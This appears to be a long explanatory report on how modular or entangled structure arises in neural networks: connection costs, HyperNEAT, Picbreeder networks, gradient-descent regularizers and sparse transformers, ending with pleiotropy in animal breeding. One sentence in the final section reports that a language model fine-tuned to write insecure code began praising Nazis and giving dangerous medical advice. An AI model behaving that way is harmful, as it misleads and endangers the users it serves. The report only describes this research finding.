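A separate search found perfectly accurate networks with nearly every combination of connection cost and modularity, so selection for accuracy alone does not favor the modular ones. The perfectly accurate networks with the lowest connection cost were modular, and selecting for low cost pushed populations toward them. Making mutations that remove connections ten times as common as those that add them did not have this effect, so more frequent loss of connections was not enough without selection against them.

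Some of the increase in Q probably comes from sparseness. Random networks with low connection costs also tended to have higher Q, and the connection cost raised Q even on a task that needs information from all eight pixels at once, though by less. The neurons that solved each side's subproblem are better evidence of modular function. The lower cost of connecting neighboring inputs does not seem to explain why the left and right inputs separated, since shuffling the inputs' positions made no significant difference to accuracy or Q, and a cost on the number of connections, regardless of length, also produced modular networks.

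Combining a connection cost with alternating goals gave higher modularity than either alone. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that a connection cost also leads modules to form a hierarchy. Without the cost, no hierarchy formed even when the task was hierarchical. Hierarchy improved adaptation to new environments even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

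### Regular wiring is not modular wiring

HyperNEAT did badly on the retina task. A network that keeps the two sides apart until the last layer needs at most 69 of the 121 possible connections, or 57%. The best HyperNEAT networks used a median of 94% to 96%, whether the goal was fixed or alternating. Clune, Beckmann and colleagues (2010) first reported this difficulty, and Clune's dissertation describes several attempts to find the cause:

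- Disabling all connections between the two sides by hand improved accuracy on most versions of the task, so HyperNEAT would have benefited from modularity.
- Raising the threshold below which the program leaves out a connection removed about as many connections, but accuracy stayed well below that of the hand-divided networks. HyperNEAT was probably removing the wrong ones.
- Placing the two sides farther apart in the coordinate system did not help.
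- On a much easier task, in which one output had to add up the left inputs and another the right inputs, HyperNEAT removed every connection between the sides in 19 of 20 runs.

HyperNEAT's encoding doesn't fully explain its poor performance, because the direct encoding also did badly on the full task. When the network only had to recognize objects on the left, however, the direct encoding passed 95% accuracy in 17 of 20 runs. HyperNEAT still had trouble producing networks that ignored the right half of the retina, but it did almost perfectly once Clune disabled the connections between the sides.

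Wiring is regular if it has a short description and modular if it has few connections between groups, so a network can have one property without the other. In the network with four inputs and four hidden neurons, giving all 16 possible connections a weight of 1 makes the wiring perfectly regular, but Q is 0. Keeping only the eight connections within the two sides and giving them random weights raises Q to 0.5, but the weights follow no pattern.

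A CPPN easily produces smooth patterns, but a boundary between modules requires a sudden gap. In the earlier example of 16 weights from one Gaussian node, the connection from −1/3 to 1/3 crosses the middle, while the one from −1 to −1/3 stays on the left. Both have a weight of 0.37a because they span the same distance, so no threshold can remove the first and keep the second. If the neurons were at −1, −0.6, 0.6 and 1, connections within a side would span at most 0.4 and those between sides at least 1.2. A preference for short connections would then produce two modules, but the experimenter would have supplied part of the solution by choosing the layout.

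### Giving HyperNEAT control over its connections

Verbancsics and Stanley (2011), in *Constraining Connectivity to Encourage Modularity in HyperNEAT*, introduced the link-expression output, a separate CPPN output that switches connections on or off independently of their weights. They also tried starting evolution with CPPNs that favor connections between nearby neurons, though later mutations could change this bias. The task was to report separately whether each side of the retina showed an object. They ran each method 100 times, for 5,000 generations per run.

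| Rule for which connections exist | Mean accuracy | Runs with a perfect network |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold on the weight | 79% | 2% |
| High threshold on the weight | 82% | 12% |
| Threshold on the weight, with weights that start out favoring short connections | 76% | 0% |
| Threshold that rises with distance | 76% | 0% |
| Separate output | 84% | 12% |
| Separate output that starts out favoring short connections | 95% | 67% |
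| Separate output that starts out favoring connections that are short from left to right | 99% | 91% |

Giving the CPPN a separate output for wiring achieved little by itself, and a preference for short connections was harmful when it acted through the weights. A threshold that rose with distance produced networks that looked modular, but it allowed a long connection only if the CPPN gave that connection a large output, which distorted the weights. Evolution could find good weights and good wiring together only when the CPPN had both the separate output and a useful starting bias.

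That bias contained knowledge about the answer, because the most successful version favored short connections only along the left-right axis, which is how the task divides. Verbancsics and Stanley see such starting points as a way to supply general geometric principles, which is reasonable for animals and robots with sensors on two sides. This approach would be less useful for a task whose parts nobody knows in advance.

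A connection cost does not require this knowledge. Huizinga, Clune and Mouret (2014), in *Evolving neural networks that are both modular and regular*, added one to HyperNEAT. The resulting networks were significantly more modular, regular and accurate than those from HyperNEAT without a cost, including a variant designed to encourage modularity. Modularity and regularity are therefore compatible, and selection could overcome the obstacle posed by HyperNEAT's smooth patterns.

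### Other indirect encodings

Some indirect encodings produce modules more easily than HyperNEAT does. Suchorzewski and Clune's *A novel generative encoding for evolving modular, regular and scalable networks* describes cellular encoding, which grows a network through cell divisions, as excellent at producing modules and hierarchy but unable to produce complex patterns that repeat with variation. HyperNEAT is excellent at producing such patterns but has difficulty with modules and hierarchy.

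An L-system may also favor modules, since it repeatedly expands symbols into groups. In Lowell's *Development as a Factor in the Evolution of Modularity in Biological Systems*, structures that evolved with an L-system were more modular than those from a similar algorithm without development. Lowell called the results preliminary and planned to repeat them with other models of development. Pollack and Lowell (2016) later made a stronger claim in the title *Developmental Encodings Promote the Emergence of Hierarchical Modularity*. If the L-system also produced sparser structures, sparseness could explain some of the difference in modularity.

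Researchers can also build the division into the encoding. Schrum, Lehman and Risi (2016), in *Using Indirect Encoding of Multiple Brains to Produce Multimodal Behavior*, gave one CPPN several groups of outputs, each of which generates a separate network for controlling a simulated robot. In one version, each network has a neuron that signals how strongly that network should take control, and the network with the strongest signal determines the robot's next action. Robots with several networks did better than those with one on tasks that required different kinds of behavior. The networks are wired separately but generated through shared inner nodes of the CPPN, so a mutation to one of those nodes can change several networks.

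### Modularity after gradient descent

According to Clune and colleagues, Jacobs and Jordan found in 1992 that penalizing long connections made trained networks more modular, but Bullinaria later failed to reproduce this with other learning algorithms.

Ordinary training produces some modular wiring. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of neurons with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. Trained networks were usually easier to divide into such groups than networks with random starting weights, and often easier than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The second comparison controls for the sizes of the weights, which training changes along with their arrangement.

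*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2021) tested for modular function by freezing a trained network's weights and learning which ones could be removed while the network still performed one chosen function. Networks often used different weights for different functions, but when a task required the same function in two places, they tended to learn it twice. HyperNEAT does nearly the opposite, since it readily reuses a pattern but has difficulty keeping parts separate.

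Engineers often build modules into large language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many separate subnetworks, called experts. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious tendency for the experts to specialize by topic, even though they were separate subnetworks.

Later work added a pressure toward modularity to the training objective. *Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) placed neurons in a geometric space and added the length of their connections, weighted by strength, to the loss. On simple tasks, such as calculating formulas with independent parts, the trained networks visibly separated into modules. This method closely resembles the evolutionary experiment that penalized connections, but uses gradient descent instead of mutation and selection. *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*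 (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded separate clusters directly. It found that clusters in ordinary pretrained models were highly intermixed, while its training method produced smaller and more separate circuits.

Researchers can also change the update rule. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues blocked parts of the gradient so that each training example updated only chosen weights. They trained a network to compress images of digits, with one half of the compressed code trained on 0 to 4 and the other half on 5 to 9. The first half then held information about the low digits that the second half lacked. The method requires someone to decide in advance which examples belong together.

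### What sparse transformers gain and lose

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested a much stronger form of sparsity by training transformer language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. After each training step, the algorithm kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

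The researchers then chose simple tasks in Python code and, for each task, removed as much of each model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The remaining part was the circuit for that task. Among models with similar general performance, circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary dense ones.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In a sparse model, one neuron detected quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The researchers could check this explanation by deleting parts of the circuit, or by deleting the rest of the model.

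Small circuits make functions easier to separate, but two small circuits may share neurons, so circuit size is not a direct measure of modularity. At a fixed model size, greater sparsity made circuits simpler but reduced capability. Increasing model size improved this trade-off, but sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal capability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

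Clune, Mouret and Lipson had found that a connection cost improved accuracy. The two results seem to conflict, but they come from different tasks and training methods. The retina task divides neatly into two parts, and evolution had trouble finding good settings for all the possible connections. Gradient descent can adjust a very large number of weights efficiently, and predicting text may benefit from many weak interactions that a sparse network loses.

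### How much the encoding contributes

The strongest evidence is for connection costs and sparsity, because several experiments changed these while keeping the encoding the same. A connection cost increased modularity under both a direct encoding and HyperNEAT, and similar penalties also increase it in networks trained by gradient descent. The structure of the task affects whether the modules do useful, separate jobs. If a task has no independent parts, a connection cost can still raise the modularity score Q, but it cannot give the modules independent jobs.

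The encoding mainly affects how easily a search finds modular wiring. HyperNEAT makes it harder, while cellular encoding and perhaps L-systems make it easier. Indirect encodings have a clearer advantage when a network needs many similar modules, since one set of instructions can build them all. Even then, the encoding may not produce the modules itself. Hamidi and colleagues copied each module in their memory networks themselves, and the hypernetwork generated only the connections between them.

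If one set of instructions builds two modules, a useful mutation can improve both at once, but evolution cannot change just one of them until the encoding allows the two to differ. Engineers who want parts they can modify separately therefore have more reason to add a connection cost than to adopt an indirect encoding.

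## Entangled representations in evolved and trained image networks

A CPPN that draws a picture is small enough for researchers to inspect every neuron, so they can compare two networks that draw the same picture but work differently inside. Some of the networks that visitors bred on Picbreeder are well organized, in that adjusting a single connection may change a mouth or a shadow and little else. Networks trained with gradient descent to draw the same pictures lack this organization. Since both kinds are CPPNs, the difference must come from how the search proceeded rather than from the encoding.

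### How visitors bred pictures

Picbreeder launched in 2008 and closed around 2016. Visitors started from simple random patterns or from a picture someone else had published. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and the NEAT algorithm mutated and recombined their CPPNs to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture at any point. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of 9,758 published pictures with their ancestry.

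Each CPPN received a pixel's position and the pixel's distance from the center. Woolley and Stanley (2011) report in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that the first networks had five connections and one hidden neuron. Mutations could add connections and neurons but never remove them.

Individual visitors sometimes had a goal, but the site as a whole had none. Its best-known picture, a skull, appeared after 74 generations. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and nobody selected them because they looked like a skull.

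### Connections that change one feature

Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, examined what each connection does in 13 Picbreeder networks. Their software moves one weight through its full range of −3 to 3 and redraws the picture at every step. They described in words what changed and grouped connections with similar effects. One network's picture seemed to contain several distinct things, and the other 12 networks were those from which visitors had branched most often.

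The first picture, "Spotlight Casting Shadow", shows an object, its shadow and a spotlight. Some connections changed only the size of the object, some only the shadow, and some only the size or position of the spotlight. Others changed the object and shadow together, as if the object really cast the shadow. None changed the object and the spotlight without also changing the shadow.

The wiring explains this pattern. One group of neurons produces a shape for both the object and the shadow, and passes it to two later groups, one for each. The spotlight has a separate group, and a final group adjusts the brightness of the whole picture. No group processes only the object and the spotlight together. In this case, modular and hierarchical wiring leads to modular variation.

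All 13 networks had some connections that each controlled a single recognizable feature, though some networks had many more than others. Huizinga and colleagues call this canalization, using the term more broadly than for resistance to disturbance. They mean that mutations readily change a picture in some ways and rarely in others, just as leg length varies between people but rarely differs between one person's two legs.

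Some of these controls persisted for many generations after they first appeared. NEAT numbers its genes, so a single connection can be traced through its descendants. In a picture titled "Doorknob", one connection changes the size and shape of the keyhole. Sixty-one generations later, the same connection changes the size of the object in "Spotlight Casting Shadow", and 35 generations after that, it changes the outline of a standing man. Another lineage preserved a group of neurons that draws a rough face, and later generations developed that face into many different ones.

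"Dolphin" is a counterexample. The picture appears to show an eye, a snout, a head and water in the background, but most connections in its network change all of them at once. The network is also a CPPN that NEAT evolved on the same website, so neither the encoding nor the algorithm guarantees separate control of a picture's parts. "Dolphin" had few descendants, and they were generally poor.

This suggests how orderly networks could spread even though visitors never saw them. Anyone who branches from a picture sees its mutants. If nearly all of them are scrambled, the visitor finds little worth publishing and the lineage tends to end. Visitors to Picbreeder therefore decided which lineages continued, and this kind of competition between lineages can favor evolvability.

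The 13 networks do not show how common such order was on the site. If orderly networks leave more descendants, choosing the 12 most-branched pictures also selects for order. The labels are also subjective. The researchers checked them for only one network, for which workers recruited online who did not know the hypothesis gave similar labels.

The procedure may also make the controls look cleaner than they were during evolution. The researchers ignored background changes that appeared only when a weight was far from its original value, generally by 1 or more. They describe Picbreeder as mutating a weight by a random amount with a variance of 1, so about a third of these mutations change the weight by more than 1. A mutation could also change several weights at once, whereas the software changed one at a time.

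### A small effect in 9,585 networks

Huizinga and colleagues also studied a larger sample of 9,585 networks. No program could reliably recognize a spotlight or a mouth being changed, so they calculated each network's modularity score Q instead. They compared each network with ten random ones, which they made by adding neurons and connections at random to its published parent until the sizes matched.

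The real networks were more modular than the random ones by a median of 0.0039. With so many networks, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny. The connection cost in the retina experiment raised the median Q by 0.24, about 60 times as much. The difference may be small partly because the random networks kept the parent's structure, so the comparison measures only the modularity gained between one published picture and the next. Small gains could add up over a long lineage, but this analysis does not measure their total.

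Huizinga and colleagues defined reproductive success as the number of published pictures that visitors bred directly from a picture. Its correlation with excess modularity was 0.026, which when squared means that the two share 0.07% of their variation. For a similar measure of hierarchy, the correlation was 0.037 and the share 0.14%. They conclude that modularity gives an evolutionary advantage, but a correlation this weak could have other causes. They acknowledge that pictures on the front page gained descendants because more people saw them.

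Modular wiring is also an imperfect sign that a network controls features separately. In "Spotlight Casting Shadow", the modules that the algorithm found roughly matched those labeled by hand, but the match was less clear in other pictures. Some networks with low scores for modularity and hierarchy still had connections that controlled single features. The large sample therefore adds little to the evidence for orderly control, which comes mainly from the 13 networks that people inspected.

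### The same skull from gradient descent

In the evolved network that draws a skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early neurons and persists through the later ones. Some of the later neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose or the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth wider or make the skull appear to wink, while keeping it recognizable as a skull. Kumar and colleagues asked whether a network needs this kind of organization to draw the same picture.

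Many connections in the evolved network skip intermediate neurons, so its layered version needs extra neurons that copy a value from layer to layer until a later neuron uses it. The layered version computes the same picture, and only 24 of its internal patterns are not copies. Training the layered network from random weights took 100,000 steps, each using all 65,536 pixels.

The trained network drew a practically identical skull, but the patterns in its hidden layers were disorderly. No layer before the output represented the skull's two sides symmetrically, and many neurons produced fine-grained patterns that looked nothing like a skull. Kumar and colleagues report that changing any one of the weights usually broke the symmetry and distorted the picture incoherently.

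A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. Varying one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side without changing anything else. In the trained network, weights that changed the apple's size also altered the stem, and the stem's color changed with the background.

Based on these results, they propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that training toward a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to leave a network both fractured and entangled. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They do not claim that every use of gradient descent leads to fracture, and they expect evolution toward a single fixed target to cause fracture too.

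### How identical pictures can come from different networks

A simple picture shows how fracture can arise without changing the loss. Suppose the brightness at horizontal position x should be |x|, so that the picture gets brighter toward both edges. One network computes |x| with a single neuron and multiplies the result by a weight w = 1. A second network has one neuron for the right half, which outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and a mirror-image neuron for the left half, with weights a = 1 and b = 1. The two networks produce identical pictures, so their loss is the same.

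Raising w to 1.2 increases the brightness from 0.5 to 0.6 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Raising a to 1.2 makes the same change only at x = 0.5. The second network is fractured because it represents one fact about the picture twice.

This difference affects later learning. Suppose new training examples require the picture to be brighter but include only points on the right. In the first network, gradient descent raises w, which also brightens the left side, but in the second it raises a, which leaves the left side unchanged. The two networks therefore generalize differently to the left side, even though they originally produced the same picture.

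Now suppose a single network has all three neurons, and gradient descent adjusts only w, a and b. The picture is right whenever w + a = 1 and w + b = 1, which many combinations satisfy. The one that training reaches depends on where it starts:

| Starting weights (w, a, b) | Final weights (w, a, b) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (−0.5, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.17, 0.83, 0.83) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

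When training starts from zero, the shared neuron learns twice as fast as the separate neurons because it reduces errors on both sides, but the separate neurons still end up producing a third of the picture. From the second starting point, they produce most of it. In the last row, the shared neuron already produces the whole picture when training begins, so there is no error to reduce and gradient descent leaves the separate neurons at zero.

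The encoding, update rule and objective are the same in all three rows, and only the history differs. History may also have mattered for the evolved skull. According to Kumar and colleagues, its ancestors became symmetric between generations 20 and 36, before they had a face, so later mutations could add features to a pattern that was already symmetric. The trained network had to match every part of the finished skull from the start.

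### How well the comparison holds up

A network can look entangled simply because each feature depends on more than one weight. Suppose two weights, u and v, set the height of a mouth to u + v and the size of the eyes to u − v. Changing either weight alone alters both features. But raising both by the same amount alters only the mouth, so the features can be controlled separately by changing the two weights together.

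Kumar and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they used principal component analysis, which replaces a layer's neurons with combinations of them, ordered by how much of the variation in activity each explains. The trained skull network looked slightly more orderly in this form, but still far less orderly than the evolved one. Second, they picked random columns of weights and moved all the weights in a column together in a random direction. The evolved network's picture changed in meaningful ways and stayed symmetric, while the trained network's picture became distorted.

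These tests are more convincing for symmetry than for separate features. Adding or subtracting symmetric patterns always gives another symmetric pattern, so if every feature in a layer were symmetric under some choice of combinations, the individual neurons would be symmetric too. In the trained network they are not. Separate controls for the mouth and eyes are easier to miss because, as in the example with u and v, a random direction would almost always change both features even if there is a direction that changes only one.

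The disorder might also have come from the unusual mixture of sine, Gaussian and other functions in these networks. To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained ordinary networks whose neurons all use ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. These networks were disorderly too. Their hidden patterns often looked like the skull overlaid with fine irregular patterns that canceled out in the final picture.

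The researchers chose which weight changes to display. They say they tried to show both networks in their best light while keeping the examples representative of most weights, and they published the full set. Chosen examples are a reasonable way to illustrate a difference between the networks, but they don't measure its size. Comparing the left and right halves of each altered picture would be an easy way to score symmetry, at least. A fair test would change each picture by the same total amount.

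A larger concern is how the evolved networks were chosen. The skull, butterfly and apple are notable discoveries from an archive of thousands, and "Dolphin" shows that not all Picbreeder networks are as orderly. Comparing the best products of one search with ordinary products of another exaggerates the difference between typical networks. The three pictures do show that much better organized networks can produce the same output. Measuring how often each method finds such networks would require a random sample of Picbreeder pictures and several training runs for each one.

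### Giving NEAT a fixed target

The skull comparison changed both the update rule and the objective, but Woolley and Stanley changed only the objective. They took six pictures that visitors had bred on Picbreeder and made each one a fixed target for the same NEAT software, with the same settings where possible. A program, instead of visitors, selected parents by how closely they resembled the target.

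NEAT consistently failed to reproduce its own earlier results. It reached the target for the simpler pictures, but with much larger networks than the originals, and it never reached the target for the more complex ones. The encoding could represent these pictures and the algorithm had found them before, so the new method of selection must have caused the failure.

Their explanation is that a fixed target rewards the wrong intermediate steps. A symmetric crescent may be a useful ancestor of a skull, but it matches few of the skull's pixels. A mutation that corrects one small patch raises the score immediately, even if it makes the network harder to improve later. After many such corrections, the network is a collection of local repairs. Huizinga and colleagues similarly argue that a visitor is more likely to pick a picture in which the whole keyhole has grown than one in which a few of its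 pixels have changed color.

Experience on the site fits this explanation. Visitors who tried to breed a particular image, such as a butterfly, usually failed, while newcomers with no goal often found an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations.

The experiment is good evidence that selection toward a fixed target can harm evolved networks. However, a large network is not necessarily entangled, since the extra neurons might do almost nothing. Changing each weight in the re-evolved networks, as Huizinga and colleagues did with the originals, would help show whether they are entangled. The experiment also replaced human judgment with a pixel-by-pixel comparison. People may favor symmetry even when they have a goal, so part of the effect could come from how the program measured resemblance.

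### AI agents in place of visitors

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing the visitors with AI models that can interpret both images and text. They gave the models no target. Ten agents worked in parallel. In each session, an agent started from random patterns or a published picture, chose parents from 15 candidates for 20 generations, and published a picture with a title.

The agents' collections were less varied and striking than the human one. In one human lineage, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car. The agents reached a car through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, which are mostly much closer to each other in meaning.

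Sakana AI's project summary, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, reports that a skull image evolved by the agents changed smoothly when researchers perturbed its network, and was less fractured than a skull that gradient descent optimized directly. If this holds for other pictures, orderly networks can evolve without human visitors. However, the agents learned from human-made material, so they may share the human preference for symmetry and recognizable objects.

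A lineage in which nobody chooses would be a useful control. Earle and colleagues ran a version of their system with random actions. Its pictures scored 0.082 for how closely they matched a list of 1,824 common objects, compared with 0.087 when the agents made the choices. By this measure, the agents' preferences made only a modest difference. Testing individual weights in the randomly bred networks would show how much of the order comes from selection and how much from growing a small CPPN one mutation at a time.

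### The wiring that evolution left behind

Kumar and colleagues also trained a network with NEAT's original wiring to draw the skull, without first arranging the wiring in layers. The network kept exactly the evolved connections but started with random weights. All three runs got stuck and failed to draw the skull, so the evolved wiring alone was not enough for gradient descent to find the evolved solution. We cannot tell from these runs whether a successful run on this wiring would have produced a more orderly representation.

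The layered version solved the training problem by connecting every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next, including many pairs that the evolved network leaves unconnected. These extra connections have weights of zero in the evolved solution, but training started them at random values. The trained network therefore had many more ways to split a feature among several neurons, just as the three-neuron example has more ways to do so than a network that contains only the shared neuron.

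Sparser wiring may reduce this problem. There are early signs that removing redundant connections from a trained image network and retraining it can make its hidden patterns more orderly. The result seems to depend heavily on which connections remain and how many layers the network has, so sparseness alone is probably not enough.

None of these tests reproduces how the evolved network grew. NEAT found weights that worked in a small network before adding to it, whereas the training runs began with the full network and random weights. A closer test would train a small network with gradient descent, then add neurons gradually while keeping the weights already learned.

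### Gradient descent with a different objective

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) obtained more orderly networks by changing the loss. This suggests that gradient descent itself did not cause the disorder, since changing the loss should not have helped much if it had. Stanley and Lehman worked on both this paper and the skull study.

Their method adds an autoencoder, which they call a unified factored organizer, to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal patterns. The main network trains simultaneously to perform its task and to produce internal patterns that the autoencoder can reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the reconstruction goal favors them. Engineers call this kind of addition a regularizer.

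Two networks trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, one with the organizer and one without, produced nearly the same picture, but the hidden patterns of the network with the organizer followed the butterfly's structure better. Both networks were trained with gradient descent, so changing the objective was enough to make a visible difference.

For a numerical test, Sheppard and colleagues used division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. They trained a small transformer on some of these problems and tested it on others. In a typical run without the organizer, it answered at least 99% of the training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps, but took about 79,000 steps to do as well on the test problems. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

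That run used weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights and is a well-known way to speed up grokking. Adding the organizer reduced the number of steps about 12-fold, comparing the median of eight runs for each method. Without weight decay in either version, the organizer reduced the number of steps more than 100-fold.

The speedup is large, but it applies to the best-performing of several versions of the organizer. It is measured in the transformer's training steps, which excludes the work of training the organizer. The task was also arithmetic, so the result does not show that the more orderly butterfly network would learn new pictures faster.

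Regular patterns need not be well separated, either. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest description of a skull might have no separate control for winking or for opening the jaw, since the picture contains neither movement. An organizer that rewards compression should help unify repeated parts, such as the two wings of a butterfly, but it is less likely to separate parts that never vary independently in the training data.

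Kumar and colleagues had suggested that a search without a fixed goal might be the way to reach orderly networks. Sheppard and colleagues think that it may not be necessary, and that a suitable regularizer can guide gradient descent to them. All the image experiments used CPPNs, but they differed in other ways:

| Experiment | Update rule | What it favored | Wiring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
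| Picbreeder | NEAT | Pictures that visitors liked | Grew | Some very orderly networks, some not |
| Woolley and Stanley | NEAT | Match to a fixed picture | Grew | Larger networks, or no match |
| Sakana AI | NEAT | Pictures that AI agents liked | Grew | One skull less fractured than a trained one |
| Kumar and colleagues, layered wiring | Gradient descent | Match to a fixed picture | Complete from the start | Good match, disorderly inside |
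| Kumar and colleagues, original wiring | Gradient descent | Match to a fixed picture | Complete from the start | No match |
| Sheppard and colleagues | Gradient descent | Match to a fixed picture, plus regular patterns | Complete from the start | Good match, more orderly inside |

The evidence best supports the objective as a cause, because changing it made a difference under both update rules. The effect of the update rule is still unclear. The most direct test would compare NEAT and gradient descent on the same fixed picture, but NEAT often failed to draw the picture, and Woolley and Stanley mainly compared network sizes. Growth may also contribute, but these experiments didn't vary it separately.

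### From pictures to language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. They compare a CPPN's whole picture to a language model's outputs for all possible inputs. By this analogy, a model could give good answers to every input and still be fractured inside, like the trained skull network. They present this as a possibility, and their experiments on pictures do not test it.

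Kumar and colleagues draw some of their evidence from inconsistent answers. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three. They infer that it used different procedures for different objects. In 2025, the image generator in GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Such errors are consistent with fracture, but a single shared procedure could also produce them if the model encoded some inputs less accurately than others.

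GPT-4 no longer made the counting error. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training may have either unified the procedures or corrected each one separately. The skull example shows that separate correction is possible. Outward behavior is therefore not enough to tell which happened, because a fractured model and a unified one could give the same correct answers.

Studies that look inside models provide better evidence. Researchers analyzing a network trained on moves in the board game Othello found many narrow rules for particular arrangements of pieces, where a person would use a few general ones. An analysis of Anthropic's Claude found that it added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. These findings show that a network can perform well using a collection of specialized rules, but not that the rules are redundant copies of one another or that changing one would disturb unrelated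 abilities.

Language models also differ from the image networks in how they learn. A network that draws one skull can succeed by memorizing each side separately, whereas a language model is trained on the same kind of arithmetic in an enormous number of contexts, so a shared procedure may be easier to learn than thousands of separate ones. The transformer trained on modular division eventually learned a general solution, even without the organizer, as regular patterns gradually formed inside it. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one image network on two skulls, then four, eight and many more, to see whether it learns a single representation of their symmetry. They don't predict the outcome, since more examples might also produce more fragments.

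The example with left and right neurons suggests a test that can be run directly on a language model. Researchers could train a model to add by a new method in problems about one kind of object, then check whether it uses that method for other kinds. If the model has one shared procedure, the new method should carry over, just as raising w brightened both sides of the picture. If it has separate procedures, it should use the new method mostly for the objects it was trained on.

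## Side effects of changing one trait in animals and language models

Breeding animals for one trait can change other traits, and training a language model on one narrow task can change its behavior on others. The best-known example in animals is a Siberian experiment that bred foxes for tameness. By the usual account, the foxes also developed white patches, curled tails and floppy ears, but biologists disagree about how much of this is true. Researchers reported in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code also led it to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Many research groups have reproduced this effect, though they disagree about its cause.

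### How many traits a gene affects

The most direct way to measure pleiotropy is to disable ("knock out") one gene at a time and record which traits change. In 2010, Wang, Liao and Zhang analyzed such data for yeast, nematode worms and mice. Disabling most genes appreciably changed only a small fraction of the traits, and groups of genes tended to affect the same groups of traits. Biologists call this pattern modular pleiotropy. The rival view, called universal pleiotropy or the omnigenic hypothesis, is that every gene can be expected to affect every trait. Recent studies favor the modular view, according to *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*.

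Part of the disagreement is about how small an effect can be and still count. If a gene changes one trait a lot and 99 others a thousandth as much, a small study will find only the large effect, while a large enough study will find all 100.

The modules also overlap. In *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis*, Zou, Sriswasdi and colleagues (2008) used data from experiments that reduced the activity of individual genes in worm embryos. They found extensive pleiotropy, but only a small proportion of the genes were highly pleiotropic. They suggest that these genes connect modules that are otherwise partly separate.

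Evidence from humans comes mainly from association studies, which look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a given trait. A variant associated with two traits does not necessarily affect both directly. It may affect one trait and lie close on the chromosome to a variant that affects the other, so that people usually inherit the two together, which geneticists call linkage. One trait may also cause the other, as when a variant raises cholesterol and the higher cholesterol contributes to heart disease.

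Knocking out a gene probably causes more side effects than ordinary genetic differences do. In simulations of yeast and *E. coli* metabolism, *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* found that variants that weakened a gene often affected only some of the traits that changed when the gene stopped working. Nearly all the pleiotropy came from reactions depending on each other, rather than from genes whose products do several jobs.

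Many knockout effects also depend on the rest of the genome. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* reports knocking out the same 100 regulatory genes in two strains of yeast. About 85% of the effects on other genes' activity differed between the strains. The shared effects tended to be related to the missing gene's normal function. *Decoupling gene functions from knockout effects by evolutionary analyses* examines a single yeast gene and reports that its seemingly unrelated knockout effects were mostly not heritable in a population. Selection acts on heritable differences, so knockout effects are a poor guide to what will change when a breeder selects for one trait.

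### Breeding foxes for tameness

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know whether selection for tameness alone could produce the other traits that Charles Darwin had noticed in domesticated animals, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. In 1959 Belyaev began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms and bred those that reacted least fearfully when a person put a hand into the cage. In each generation, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females became parents (*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* describes the procedure). The breeders occasionally brought in foxes from other Siberian farms to limit inbreeding.

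*The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations the foxes showed changes nobody had selected for, including tail wagging, white spots, floppy ears and curly tails. But the description of the breeding procedure lists tail wagging toward people among the behaviors that qualified a fox to breed, so tail wagging may have been part of the selected trait rather than a side effect.

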